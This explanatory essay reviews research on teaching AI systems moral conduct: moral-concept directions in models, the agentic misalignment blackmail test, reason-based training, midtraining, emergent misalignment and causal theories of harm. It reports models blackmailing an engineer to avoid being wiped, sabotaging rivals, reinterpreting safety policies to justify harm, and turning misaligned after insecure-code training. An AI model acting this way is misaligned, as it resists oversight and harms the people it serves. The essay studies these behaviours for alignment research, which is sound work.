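They then rescaled *v* to length one. The product *v* · *h* measures how far the model's activity on a new text lies in that direction. If the model has some concept of care, texts about care should score higher than other texts. The team checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern and that were not used to construct *v*.

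In all seven base models, each of the five concerns was distinguishable from the comparison texts, by between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations. These gaps are modest. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, even the largest gap would mean that the moral text scored higher in only about 69% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The figures also come from whichever layer separated the texts best, which makes the gaps look larger. Further training widened the gap for care by 0.35 in the smaller Llama model but narrowed all five gaps in the smallest Qwen model.

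A concept that researchers can detect in a model may have no effect on the model's behaviour. Yu and colleagues therefore changed each model's activity while it answered a standard questionnaire about moral attitudes, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the change. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to α, towards the concern when α was positive and away from it when α was negative. The changes also shifted answers about general values and political views in ways that fit research on people.

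This is good evidence that the directions affect models' answers to questions about their values. But rating compassion as important on a questionnaire is very different from acting compassionately, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not comprehensively measure effects on other behaviour, such as refusals.

The directions may also partly track a text's topic. When the team broke them down into finer features, some care features in a Llama model distinguished physical suffering from emotional distress. But one feature classed under authority responded to job titles such as "assistant professor", and another classed under care responded to descriptions of low-calorie food. A model could recognise that a story concerns loyalty without understanding why the betrayal in it was wrong.

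Having a moral concept also does not determine how a model will use it. Lazar describes a base model as something like a superposition of billions of possible personas, one of which later training makes dominant. Some of those personas are cruel, and pretraining makes the same concepts available to them as to the kind ones. A torturer in a novel, for example, needs an excellent grasp of what causes pain.

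Aristotle's pupil practises good conduct first and learns the reasons for it later, but a language model is trained on text containing many of those reasons before anyone trains its conduct. Aristotle observed that students could repeat the words of an argument before they understood it, because the knowledge had yet to become part of them. If a language model is like these students, fine-tuning would have to supply the practice that an upbringing gives a person, whether or not it helps to include the reasons again at that stage.

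### Which requirements survive

Teaching moral behaviour does not always require prior understanding. Children learn to share before they understand why they should, and a simple machine can learn a narrow job from labelled examples alone. A robot with a wide range of duties needs some tendency to generalise, but it could start with concepts and tendencies that fall well short of understanding.

Language models may already understand some morality before developers train their conduct, and so meet the requirement that understanding come before teaching. But each model began as a set of random values that understood nothing. If it understood something by the end of pretraining, training produced that understanding, which the puzzle about prior understanding was supposed to rule out.

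The capacity requirement is much harder to deny, but it may be trivial, since a system must have had the capacity to learn whatever it learns. The requirement is useful only if the capacity is specified in advance. One candidate is the ability to apply a correction to other cases. Suppose someone tells the robot that it should not have told a patient's daughter about the patient's fall. A robot with this ability would also stop mentioning the patient's new tablets to her son, but would still ring for an ambulance if she couldn't get up. A robot without it could learn from corrections only one case at a time, which might be enough in a single household with a fixed routine but not in an unfamiliar home.

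Requiring that teaching end in understanding is reasonable for some jobs but not for others. A robot that reminds people to take their tablets has learned its job once it does so dependably. A robot with wider duties could behave faultlessly in every lesson by relying on something that fails elsewhere. Near the end of the *Meno*, Socrates says that a true opinion about the road to Larissa guides a traveller as well as knowledge does, but that true opinions tend to run away until people tie them down by working out the reason. He also says that the new opinions of a boy he has questioned about squares are like a dream, and will become knowledge only if someone keeps questioning the boy in many different ways. A developer could likewise keep questioning a robot after it has stopped making mistakes.

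## Experiments that compare training on reasons with training on conduct

If understanding the reasons for moral conduct makes a system more reliable, copies of a language model trained on reasons should do wrong less often in unfamiliar situations than copies trained on conduct alone. Several teams ran versions of this comparison in 2026. The results mostly favour training on reasons, but that training usually included something else that could have helped.

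### The agentic misalignment test

Many of these experiments measured conduct with an agentic misalignment test, a fictional scenario in which a model acting on its own can reach its goal or avoid replacement by doing something plainly wrong. In the best-known version, the model handles a company's email and is told to serve American interests. The emails reveal that a man with the approval of the company's leaders is about to wipe the model, and that he is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair unless he calls off the wipe, or it can answer the emails and let him go ahead. In other versions, it can leak company secrets, sabotage a competing AI's work or frame somebody for a crime.

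The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model does the wrong thing. *Teaching Claude why*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of the original 2025 report, whose researchers found at least some willingness to do such things in models from every major developer they tested. They knew of no such case outside experiments.

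The test is a useful measure because nobody seriously disputes that blackmail is wrong, whereas people can argue about whether the care robot should ring the woman's children. For the same reason, passing is a modest achievement, since a model that never blackmailed anyone might still handle the situation in the kitchen badly.

### Right conduct with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the full version of Anthropic's study, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first asked why Claude failed the test. Nearly all its safety training had consisted of conversations, with no tools for sending email or running programs. They concluded that in unfamiliar settings the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if training had tied good conduct to the Claude character.

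The team then tried to correct this by training the model on examples of good conduct. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the test, ran the model on them, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not misbehave. Although these examples closely resembled the test, training on them cut the average misalignment rate over three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) by only about a third, from 22% to 15%.

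Next, the team kept the same kind of scenario but changed the responses. When generating transcripts, they instructed the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted this instruction before training, so the training data contained only the situations and the responses.

In one response written without the instruction, the agent mostly discusses its duty to keep fishing boats safe, then briefly rules out sabotaging a rival system. In one written with the instruction, the agent considers why altering performance data would be falsification and plans to object openly to the unfair measure that made cheating tempting. Both agents behave properly. Training on the responses with more ethical reasoning reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of this data reduced it to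 about 1%. Unequal amounts of data don't seem to explain the difference, because the team got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set.

This is good evidence that the text surrounding a right act affects what a model learns from it, but weaker evidence about reasons in particular. The deleted instruction asked for honesty, openness and deference as well as careful thought, so the responses probably showed a more scrupulous character. A model could pick up that character without understanding why its choices were right. The "reasoning" in these transcripts was also the explanation the model gave in its response, since the team had switched off the private reasoning Claude can do before it answers.

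### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues then made the training material less like the test. In their "difficult advice" set, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, wants automatic defences to act on more of the network without human approval. The approval rule dates from 2019, when an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The model declines to name a new limit, asks what went wrong in 2019, and suggests letting the system take small, reversible steps immediately but requiring human approval for dangerous ones.

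Training on 3 million tokens of the advice lowered the misalignment rate as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did best overall on an automated assessment of many other kinds of misbehaviour, whereas training on the scenarios brought no improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

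Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on scenarios like those in the test, so its score is weaker evidence than the scores of later models. The test also covers only a narrow range of conduct. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found new kinds of wrongdoing when they searched for them in simulations with models from six developers.

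The larger set of scenarios resembling the test apparently also contained ethical reasoning. If so, training on reasons was not enough to produce good conduct in other settings, and the kind of case the reasons accompanied also mattered.

Moving from advice to action means using a reason in a new case, which is roughly what Hills's definition would lead one to expect from a learner who understands. Dishaw's hedge fund manager fails to take this step, since he could advise others very well about price gouging and still raise his own prices. A conversation about power grids would not have helped a model that had only memorised what to do on finding an affair in an inbox.

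The way the team prepared the advice complicates this reading. They instructed the model to follow Anthropic's constitution when writing each response, then had a fresh copy compare the response with the relevant section and rewrite it. Without this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than the original 22%. The first drafts were presumably full of reasons too, so advice that contained reasons had almost no effect until its quality improved. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, which would support the reliability claim, but it may instead have made the tone steadier or brought the verdicts closer to the constitution.

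A team at Google DeepMind also found this stage the most important. Their paper, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, recommends that developers with little money save their best models for criticising and rewriting the training material. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on conversations that showed desirable traits, and the traits carried over to quite different settings, including the agentic misalignment test.

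In an early attempt to teach Gemini to judge when to act and when to check with the user, a team wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification. The trained model then asked for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask without teaching it when to ask. An explanation in each example might have helped, but the team instead used a program to search the whole collection for patterns that occurred too often.

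Other results suggest that training on conduct works better when it covers more varied situations. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to their ordinary safety exercises, in which users make harmful requests. The tools were useless for the requests, and the researchers added no reasons, but the model improved faster on the misalignment tests. The effect was small but statistically significant. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. Rewarding conduct can therefore have wide effects, although a grader may also reward a model for explaining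 itself well.

### Documents and stories

A developer can also explain right conduct through documents instead of conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends its models to have, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority for their training. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write invented blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers about the constitution, then trained a model on them as if they were more pretraining text. These documents taught the constitution's content better than conversations containing the same information. Training on the documents together with stories about AIs behaving admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning.

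A model might memorise such documents without understanding their point, as Eleanor accepted Mary's reason for not eating meat. Kutasov and colleagues reply that the models that recalled the constitution best also tended to blackmail least. But the models had been trained on different amounts of it, and more training could have improved recall and conduct separately. The models also answered differently when the team asked what Claude thinks than when it asked what they themselves think, so they may have learned some of the material as facts about somebody else. Similarly, the Google DeepMind team found that early versions of Gemini trained on documents could recite the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

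In one experiment, 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs substantially lowered the misalignment rate, although the team had not aimed the stories at blackmail or similar temptations. The team chose stories partly because they can narrate a character's reasons, but stories also change what sort of character a model expects an AI to be. Pretraining text includes many science fiction stories in which AIs turn on people, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes evidence that models tend to return to habits they learned in pretraining. If the email scenario reads like the opening of such a story, fiction about well-behaved AIs might suggest a different ending without teaching the model why blackmail is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

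OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested documents of this sort, with discouraging results. It trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents in which AIs chose well and another on the same number in which they chose badly. The documents gave the AI's reasons for avoiding the other option. Both copies then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The copy that had read about good choices did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. The two copies showed no consistent difference in more realistic conversations and agent tasks, though the one that had read about good choices behaved better in a blackmail scenario.

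In the conversation tests, both copies did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. The researchers suggest that training on documents about AI misbehaviour made the issue more salient, whatever the fictional AIs chose to do. If they are right, such documents may help a model detect that something is morally at stake, which is part of moral sensitivity, without improving its understanding of the reasons.

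### Reasons read before examples

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about a model spec after pretraining and before the fine-tuning that teaches conduct. This stage, which they call midtraining, gives the model the reasons before the examples.

The first experiment used preferences about cheese. One copy of a small Llama model was trained on documents that explained the preferences by the value of affordable, accessible things, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by attachment to American culture. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations in which an assistant expressed these preferences, such as favouring cream cheese over Brie. In tests on art, transport and fashion, the copy trained on the affordability documents favoured cheaper things. The other copy endorsed more pro-American positions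 on economic and cultural questions. The conversations were consistent with either value, just as a care robot's record can be consistent with many rules, and the earlier documents influenced which value the model learned.

The documents could also have taught each value directly, with the cheese adding nothing. Li and colleagues found that documents without the cheese conversations worked less well than the two together. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined this more closely by repeating the experiment on six models. Let *T* be how strongly a model's answers express the value. If the documents change what the model learns from the cheese, they should raise *T* by more when cheese training follows than when it does not:

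[*T*(documents, cheese) − *T*(no documents, cheese)] − [*T*(documents, no cheese) − *T*(no documents, no cheese)] > 0

For example, if the documents raised *T* by 0.10 on their own and by 0.25 when cheese training followed, the result would be 0.15. Of the twelve results from six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model showed the effect for America but not for affordability, and a Mistral model showed the reverse. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the original materials and trained each model only once, so their results are rough. They still suggest that the effect in the cheese experiment can occur but isn't reliable enough for a developer to count on.

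Li and colleagues also tried the method on agentic misalignment. They wrote a spec explaining why fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model should distrust the thought that its ends justify its means. The spec also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. They trained the models first on documents about this spec, then on ordinary single-turn conversations consistent with it.

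The comparison was with deliberative alignment, a method developed at OpenAI. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains, a capable reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant safety policies, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. Developers train a model on the reasoning and answers, leaving the policies out of the request, so that it learns to recall the right policy and think through how it applies. Li and colleagues copied only this fine-tuning stage. Baines and colleagues later ran the test again on the models that Li's team had released, with the results in brackets:

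| Model | Before the training | Deliberative alignment | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% (67%) | 48% (48%) | 5% (3%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% (51%) | 14% (14%) | 7% (11%) |

The difference is very large for Qwen2.5 but modest for Qwen3, and Baines and colleagues measured a still smaller one. When deliberative alignment used 80,000 training conversations instead of a few thousand, it matched training on documents on Qwen3, and both methods brought misalignment close to zero. Training on documents therefore greatly reduced the data needed for that model, but more conversations could achieve the same result, at least on this test.

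These figures compare two ways of supplying reasons, rather than reasons with bare conduct, because deliberative alignment also trains a model on reasoning. Li and colleagues come closer to the original question when they remove the written-out reasoning from the conversations. Training on documents followed by these plainer conversations still beat deliberative alignment on both models. Conversations alone did much less, and so did documents alone, which suggests that reading the reasons could not replace practice.

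The models in this part of the study had already learned to be assistants. One commenter discussing *Model spec midtraining* (2026) on the forum LessWrong worried that such a model might treat the documents as a description of what its developers want to see and play along. It would then have learned much about the spec's reasons without adopting them.

### How easily other training undoes it

If a model understands why it should act a certain way, a few bad examples should not easily change its conduct. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. Some copies read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the copies that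 had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model had followed the charter 90% of the time, but now did so only 13% of the time, although it could still recite the charter and claimed to prefer it. The reverse experiment had a smaller effect, with a few examples favouring the charter cutting profit-seeking from 92% to 46%.

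The agentic misalignment results held up better, but they also weakened. When 2% of the training responses were rewritten to violate the spec, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31% if it had been trained on the documents, and from 44% to 65% if it had not. When 20% were rewritten, the model trained on the documents did no better than an untrained one.

Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the examples, so the models met them only in the documents. One model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the missing rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that had not read the documents. A Gemma model followed them 37% of the time, compared with 26%. This carry-over is weak, but we can learn little from it about moral reasons, because a model can only remember an arbitrary shipping rule, whereas one that understands why deception is wrong might work out that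 a new kind of deception is wrong.

Fine-tuning differs from reading because it changes a model's internal values directly. A person who truly understood why blackmail is wrong would not abandon that view after reading a few stories that approve of blackmailers. The nearest human comparison to fine-tuning may be a drug or a brain injury, and people do not usually conclude from a patient's changed behaviour that the patient never understood anything. The results still show that whatever the documents gave these models was fragile, which matters to a developer who relies on a robot to keep behaving well after further training.

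### Reasons or more detailed rules

Developers disagree about how much the documents that set out a model's intended behaviour should rely on explanation. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* cites a flat prohibition in OpenAI's Model Spec on generating certain sexual content. Li and colleagues associate the Model Spec with teaching models to follow clear rules, and Anthropic's constitution with cultivating judgement and values that a model can apply in context. Anthropic also issues specific guidelines, for example on medical advice and cybersecurity, but it says that these should never conflict with the constitution, and it wants Claude to recognise the deeper intention that it should behave safely and ethically. The difference is one of emphasis, since Anthropic's constitution contains some absolute prohibitions and OpenAI's Model Spec explains many of its rules.

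The usual argument for training a model on reasons is that they carry over to situations nobody foresaw. But more detailed rules also cover more cases, and values may be too vague to restrain a model that rationalizes bad conduct.

Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added explanations of the values behind them, and the third instead added detailed subrules to match the second's length. They then trained the Qwen models on equal amounts of material from each spec. Both the explanations and the subrules lowered the misalignment rate compared with the rules alone, so subrules can also extend a rule to new situations.

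Explanations had a clearer advantage against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policies to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This fits McDowell's point that stating a rule does not prevent a learner from misinterpreting it. An explanation seems to make some misreadings harder to sustain, because a policy is harder to use as a justification for harm when its stated purpose is to prevent harm.

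### The same bad code with an innocent purpose

Harmful training can also test whether purposes matter. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that misaligned answers made up 20% of responses to eight selected questions but only 6% of responses to a broader set of 48.

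In the study's control examples, the assistant supplied the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that training on secure code did not produce the misalignment, and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models.

The code was practically identical, but giving hidden security flaws to someone who wants working software exposes that person to harm, while giving them to a class that is studying such flaws may be helpful. The models seem to have learned different lessons from the same output depending on whether it wronged anyone, which on its face looks like sensitivity to what makes an act wrong.

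Later work supports a somewhat different explanation, in which a model treats its training examples as evidence about what kind of character it is playing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models and found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened internal features associated with sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening single features by hand made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models nearly restored good behaviour. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

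Nadaf found a similar structure in a Qwen model before any harmful training. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. On this explanation, someone who secretly adds flaws to a customer's program resembles a villain, while a teacher who shows them to students does not. The model would still need some grasp of how sabotage differs from teaching to tell these characters apart. But it could use that grasp to predict how a villain talks without treating anything as a reason against harming people.

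A simpler explanation is that the model learns to link the behaviour to the innocent purpose. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) studies a technique in which developers train a model with an instruction that calls for an unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. The model may learn to show the trait only when the instruction is present. Similarly, a model might learn to write flawed code for security courses without being pushed to change its behaviour elsewhere.

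The control also does not always work. Nadaf repeated the comparison on a model with 14 billion parameters and judged its answers to the eight original questions. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. A more sensitive measurement found the expected difference at the first step of training, where the insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers. By the end of training, the difference was no longer visible in what the model wrote.

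An experiment that held the character constant would help to separate these explanations. Developers could write two equal sets of responses with the same right conduct, length, polish and scrupulous tone, one giving relevant reasons and the other irrelevant ones. An agent refusing to blackmail Kyle might give the relevant reason that a threat would force him to act against his judgement, or the irrelevant reason that successful companies' annual reports seldom mention blackmail. If models trained on each set were equally reliable in unfamiliar situations, the content of the reasons would have contributed very little to that reliability.

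## What a system must work out to avoid doing harm

Suppose the care robot messages the woman's children about her fall, and a month later she gives in and sells her flat. Whether the message harmed her depends on what would have happened without it. It may have made no difference if she had already decided to sell, but it may have harmed her a great deal if she would otherwise have stayed in her home for years.

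On what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm, an act harms someone if they would have been better off had the agent not done it. (A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different.) Telling whether an act is harmful therefore takes some knowledge of causes and of what would have happened without the act. Computer scientists have proved theorems about how much of this knowledge a well-behaved system needs.

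### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a medical example. Half of the patients with a certain disease survive without treatment. Treatment A cures 60% of those who would have died and hurts nobody. Treatment B cures 80% of all patients and kills the other 20%, whether or not they would have recovered by themselves. For every 100 patients, the results are:

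| | 50 who would have lived untreated | 50 who would have died untreated | Total survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 50 live | 30 live, 20 die | 80 |
| Treatment B | 40 live, 10 die | 40 live, 10 die | 80 |

Both treatments have an 80% survival rate. B saves ten more people than A does, but it also kills ten who would have lived. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer A.

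In symbols, let *Y*₀ be 1 if a patient would live without treatment and 0 if not, and let *Y*ₐ be the same for treatment *a*. The expected harm of the treatment is

harm(*a*) = P(*Y*₀ = 1 and *Y*ₐ = 0)

This is 0 for A and 0.1 for B. When people can be better or worse off by degrees, harm is the average of max(0, *U*₀ − *U*ₐ), where *U* measures how well off the person would be in each case.

Survival rates alone cannot show whether a treatment kills people who would have lived without it. Suppose doctors know only that 50% of patients survive without a treatment and 80% survive with it. The treatment might kill nobody who would have lived. Or it might kill 20 of every 100 patients who would have lived, while saving all 50 who would have died. A larger trial would not show which is true, because doctors cannot both give the same patient the treatment and withhold it.

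People studying an AI system face a similar problem. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) argue in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that observing a system's choices and their results can narrow down how much harm the system believes its actions cause, but cannot determine the exact amount.

### Why rewarding good outcomes is not enough

Developers could try to make an AI doctor prefer A by deducting points for every death that follows treatment B. This would work as long as the facts stayed the same. But suppose a new strain of the disease reverses the treatments' effects, so that A now kills 20% of patients and B hurts nobody. Each treatment still has an 80% survival rate, so the new data look the same as the old, and even a system retrained on them would keep choosing A.

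Richens and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Let *J*(*a*, *x*, *y*) be any score that depends only on the act *a*, the circumstances *x* and the outcome *y*. They call an act strictly harmful if some alternative *a*′ would be at least as good for the person on average and do less harm:

E[*U* | *a*′] ≥ E[*U* | *a*] and E[harm | *a*′] < E[harm | *a*]

The theorem is that for every such score *J*, there is some change in how acts lead to outcomes after which at least one of the choices that maximise *J* is strictly harmful. It assumes that the person's preferences depend on outcomes, not only on which act the agent chooses. This must hold for at least three options, including the default that harm is measured against.

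The theorem establishes that a dangerous change exists, but not that it is likely. Better records can also help. If doctors noted whether each patient died of the disease or of the drug, the data would soon show the reversal of A and B, but not which of the poisoned patients would have recovered untreated. Under the theorem, a system trained on an ordinary score could still learn to reason about what would have happened, but the score will not always reward it for acting on that reasoning.

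The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty for harm, so the system maximises *U* − λ × harm, where λ is the weight given to harm. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any λ above zero, this objective never favours a strictly harmful act, however conditions change. But calculating the penalty requires a causal model, an account of what affects what and how.

The method was tested on a statistical model of aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia, which predicts how much each dose relieves symptoms. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. A slightly lower dose could avoid 90% of the expected harm while losing only 2% of the effect.

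General caution cannot replace the penalty. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and asks an AI assistant to manage the investment. The assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. A risk-averse system never makes the trade, and if it is risk-averse enough, it cancels the investment. It treats market fluctuations as if it had caused them. A system penalized for causing harm never lowers her expected return.

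### Disputes over how to measure harm

These calculations all compare an act with some default, and the choice of default can decide the answer. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a well-known example in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman doesn't seem to have harmed him. If Robin were Batman's loyal caddy and had received new clubs from him every season for years, people might think Batman had harmed him. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip arguably harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

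In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object to using "no treatment" as the default for the two treatments, because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. They take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative. Of every 100 patients given treatment A, 20 die. B would have saved 80% of them, so A harms 16. B kills 20 in 100 and harms all of them, including those the disease would have killed anyway. A still does less harm than B, but the difference is much smaller than when "no treatment" is the default.

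Richens and colleagues can partly answer this objection because they let the default vary with the question. If guidelines require a doctor to give treatment A and she does nothing, they would compare her conduct with giving A. By that standard, she harms the 30 patients in 100 whom A would have saved. A passing stranger who does nothing fails to help the same people but does not harm them.

Cases in which one threat preempts another are harder. Suppose a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, so the simple comparison implies that the drone did not harm them. Beckers and colleagues avoid this conclusion by asking what caused the deaths, holding fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked. Richens and colleagues avoid it by counting only the bombing's direct effects, which exclude its effect on the rebels.

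They also offer a counterexample to the rival definition. An officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. The rival definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier, though the officer could not have saved him.

A heavier penalty for harm can also produce absurd advice. In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) imagine someone who must play the game with a gun that has a one-in-six chance of killing him, but can switch to one with a one-in-seven chance. He should obviously switch. But if the two guns are independent, there is a 5/42 chance that he would have survived the old gun and the new one kills him, and a 6/42 chance of the reverse. A rule that gives a death caused by switching twice the weight of a life saved values the switch at ½ × 6/42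 − 5/42 = −1/21, so under that rule he should keep the more dangerous gun.

For Russian roulette, Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest comparing the overall chance of survival with each gun, because the result of a random spin is not a fact about the player. They would treat a choice between two snakebite antidotes differently if each failed in people with a different genetic condition, because switching antidotes would then sacrifice particular patients to save others. To weigh harm sensibly, a system would therefore need to know why an outcome is uncertain as well as how likely it is.

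The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, concludes that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" that people should replace with clearer ideas. That may go too far, since everyone in these disputes agrees that what an act causes matters. But the examples of the golf clubs and the tip suggest that working out whether an act is harmful requires both knowing what it causes and judging what people are entitled to expect, which is a moral question.

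### What coping with change requires

A different theorem supports the reliability claim more directly. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that has to make good decisions after many different changes to its surroundings. Richens and Everitt prove that anyone who knew all those decisions could use them to work out an approximate causal model of everything that affects how well the agent does.

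For example, suppose a robot should call an ambulance whenever a fracture is at least 50% likely. An experimenter tells it that, with probability *q*, something has broken the patient's hip, and that otherwise everything is as usual. The experimenter gradually raises *q*, and the robot starts calling when *q* reaches 37.5%. If *p* is the usual chance of a fracture, then 0.375 + 0.625*p* = 0.5, so the robot is in effect putting *p* at 20%. If it starts calling at a different value of *q* once the experimenter says that someone has taken up the rugs, it has in effect learned that rugs affect the chance of a fracture.

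The general statement allows for imperfect decisions. Let σ be a change to the surroundings and δ the most that the agent ever falls short of the best possible result. Suppose that for every σ in a large set,

E[*U* | agent's choice after σ] ≥ E[*U* | best choice after σ] − δ

Then the agent's choices determine a causal model in which each probability differs from the true one by at most γ(δ). This bound is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent needs only a good enough causal model to find good choices after such changes.

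The theorem explains why the robot that judges visitors by their front-door keys goes wrong. It does well in private houses without learning what makes patients agree to share information. But no robot could do well after every change in who holds keys and whom patients trust unless its choices reflected how these things are related. The argument that rules and examples cannot settle new cases did not make clear what "grasping" the grounds meant. The theorem gives part of that idea an exact meaning. Richens and Everitt write that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean a causal model.

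The proof makes demanding assumptions, however. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant feature of its surroundings, and it is told what has changed. Coping without being told would be harder, so it would require at least as much knowledge. A robot that works in one household may never face so many kinds of change, and Richens and Everitt expect that agents facing fewer changes need only part of the model. The proof also excludes special cases in which some feature never affects the average result.

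The original theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings, such as diagnosing a disease. It doesn't cover choosing between treatments A and B, as doctors would normally describe that choice, because the treatment affects whether the patient lives. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to series of decisions that do affect the surroundings.

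Other extensions change what the agent must be good at. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can reach many multi-step goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions, even if it stays in the same kind of environment. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned this. The paper also shows that coping with new environments takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in familiar ones. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion while assuming only that agents do well on average, not at every task.

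### What a causal model leaves out

These theorems show that an agent's choices contain the same information as a model, not that the agent consults a model when it decides. A huge table listing the best act after every possible change would contain that information too, although nobody would say that the table understood anything. Richens, Abel and their co-authors accept that their proof does not establish how an agent uses its model or what it knows.

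The model that Richens and Everitt recover also may not be enough to measure harm. It predicts the effects of actions, such as how many patients would survive if every doctor gave treatment B, but harm depends on what would have happened to the same patients otherwise. A system's model could contain the facts that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with either treatment, without showing which treatment kills people who would have lived. The system could therefore satisfy the 2024 theorem and still lack the knowledge that the 2022 theorem concerns.

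A system can know what causes harm without understanding why harm matters. Changing the sign of λ in the harm penalty turns a system that avoids harm into one that seeks it, and both need the same causal model, just as a poisoner has to know as much about doses as a doctor. The theorems assume a measure of good results, *U*, so they don't show why anyone should care about the patient's survival. Some philosophers think that understanding why harm matters requires feeling, while others would look for it in how the system weighs reasons.

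### Other people's beliefs and intentions

Some wrongs don't depend on harm. If the robot tells a neighbour about the woman's fall and the neighbour never mentions it, she may be no worse off, but the robot has still betrayed her confidence. Recognising many such wrongs requires a model of what people believe, want and intend. Researchers have proposed causal definitions of intent, deception and manipulation, and Richens and Everitt list these among the uses of a causal model. A model used this way must include people's mental states as well as their injuries.

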